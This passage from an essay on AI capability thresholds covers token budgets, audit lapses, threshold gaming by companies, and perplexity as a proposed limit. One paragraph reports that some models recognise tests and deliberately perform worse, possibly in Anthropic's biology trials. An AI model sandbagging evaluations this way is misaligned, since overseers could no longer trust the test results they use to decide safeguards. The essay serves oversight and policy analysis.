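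Cryptographers dealt with a similar problem by publishing formulas for lengthening keys over time. A regulator could likewise raise the token budget on a fixed schedule and correct it when prices change. The tasks need replacing too, because a test that every new model passes can't be used to decide which ones need stronger safeguards. Newer models can already break into a much better defended network than the one in AISI's 32-step attack.

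Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as models, software and users change. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds. For a threshold based on affordable access, one assumption might be that a successful break-in costs at least $10,000. If a cheaper model brought the cost below that, the finding would lapse even if nobody had completed a new audit.

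### Budgets can be gamed

Companies have a reason to stay below a capability threshold, because the required safeguards can be expensive. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing. A company could stay below the threshold by testing its model with a poor harness or training it to do badly on a known task. If a model crossed the threshold by succeeding for less than $1,000, the company could also charge $1,100 per success during the test and offer discounts afterward. Regulators could prevent that by using the cost of the computing instead of the advertised price.

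A company can also game a threshold by timing its releases. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated research that is crossed when a company's models improve at least five times faster than its earlier trend over three months or more. They calculate that Mythos Preview improved about 2.7 times faster than the trend. A company close to the limit could delay its next release to make its progress look slower, so they suggest that outside auditors may need to examine models before release.

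Even an honest company may get a misleading result, because some models can recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it. Anterola and colleagues mention this as one possible reason Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than its predecessor in Anthropic's biology trials.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose the measures themselves and protect them against gaming. They also want to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Keeping some tasks secret would help prevent gaming, but it would make the results harder for outsiders to check. One compromise is to publish the budget, the harness and the required success rate, but keep the latest tasks private until replacements are ready.

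### Perplexity as a limit

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human abilities, and raise those limits as safety improves. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the exact limits, but suggested judging when a model has reached one by combining a measure called perplexity with other tests.

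Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is:

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If the probabilities for three tokens are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

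This measure has advantages for setting a shared limit. It takes little compute to calculate, and it usually improves gradually, so companies might see the limit approaching. The model only has to read a fixed text, so testers don't have to decide how many tokens or attempts to allow.

However, predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous, and the limit might give it a reason to use more reinforcement learning.

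Perplexity also avoids the budget problem only by ignoring what users spend to run a model. It is the same whether an attacker gives the model 10 million tokens or 100 million. And an agreement to limit the best new models would do nothing when an older model's abilities became cheap enough for amateurs. Perplexity might be more useful as an early warning for developers to begin the more expensive tests. Google DeepMind already sets "alert thresholds" for a similar purpose, to prepare before a model reaches a dangerous level.
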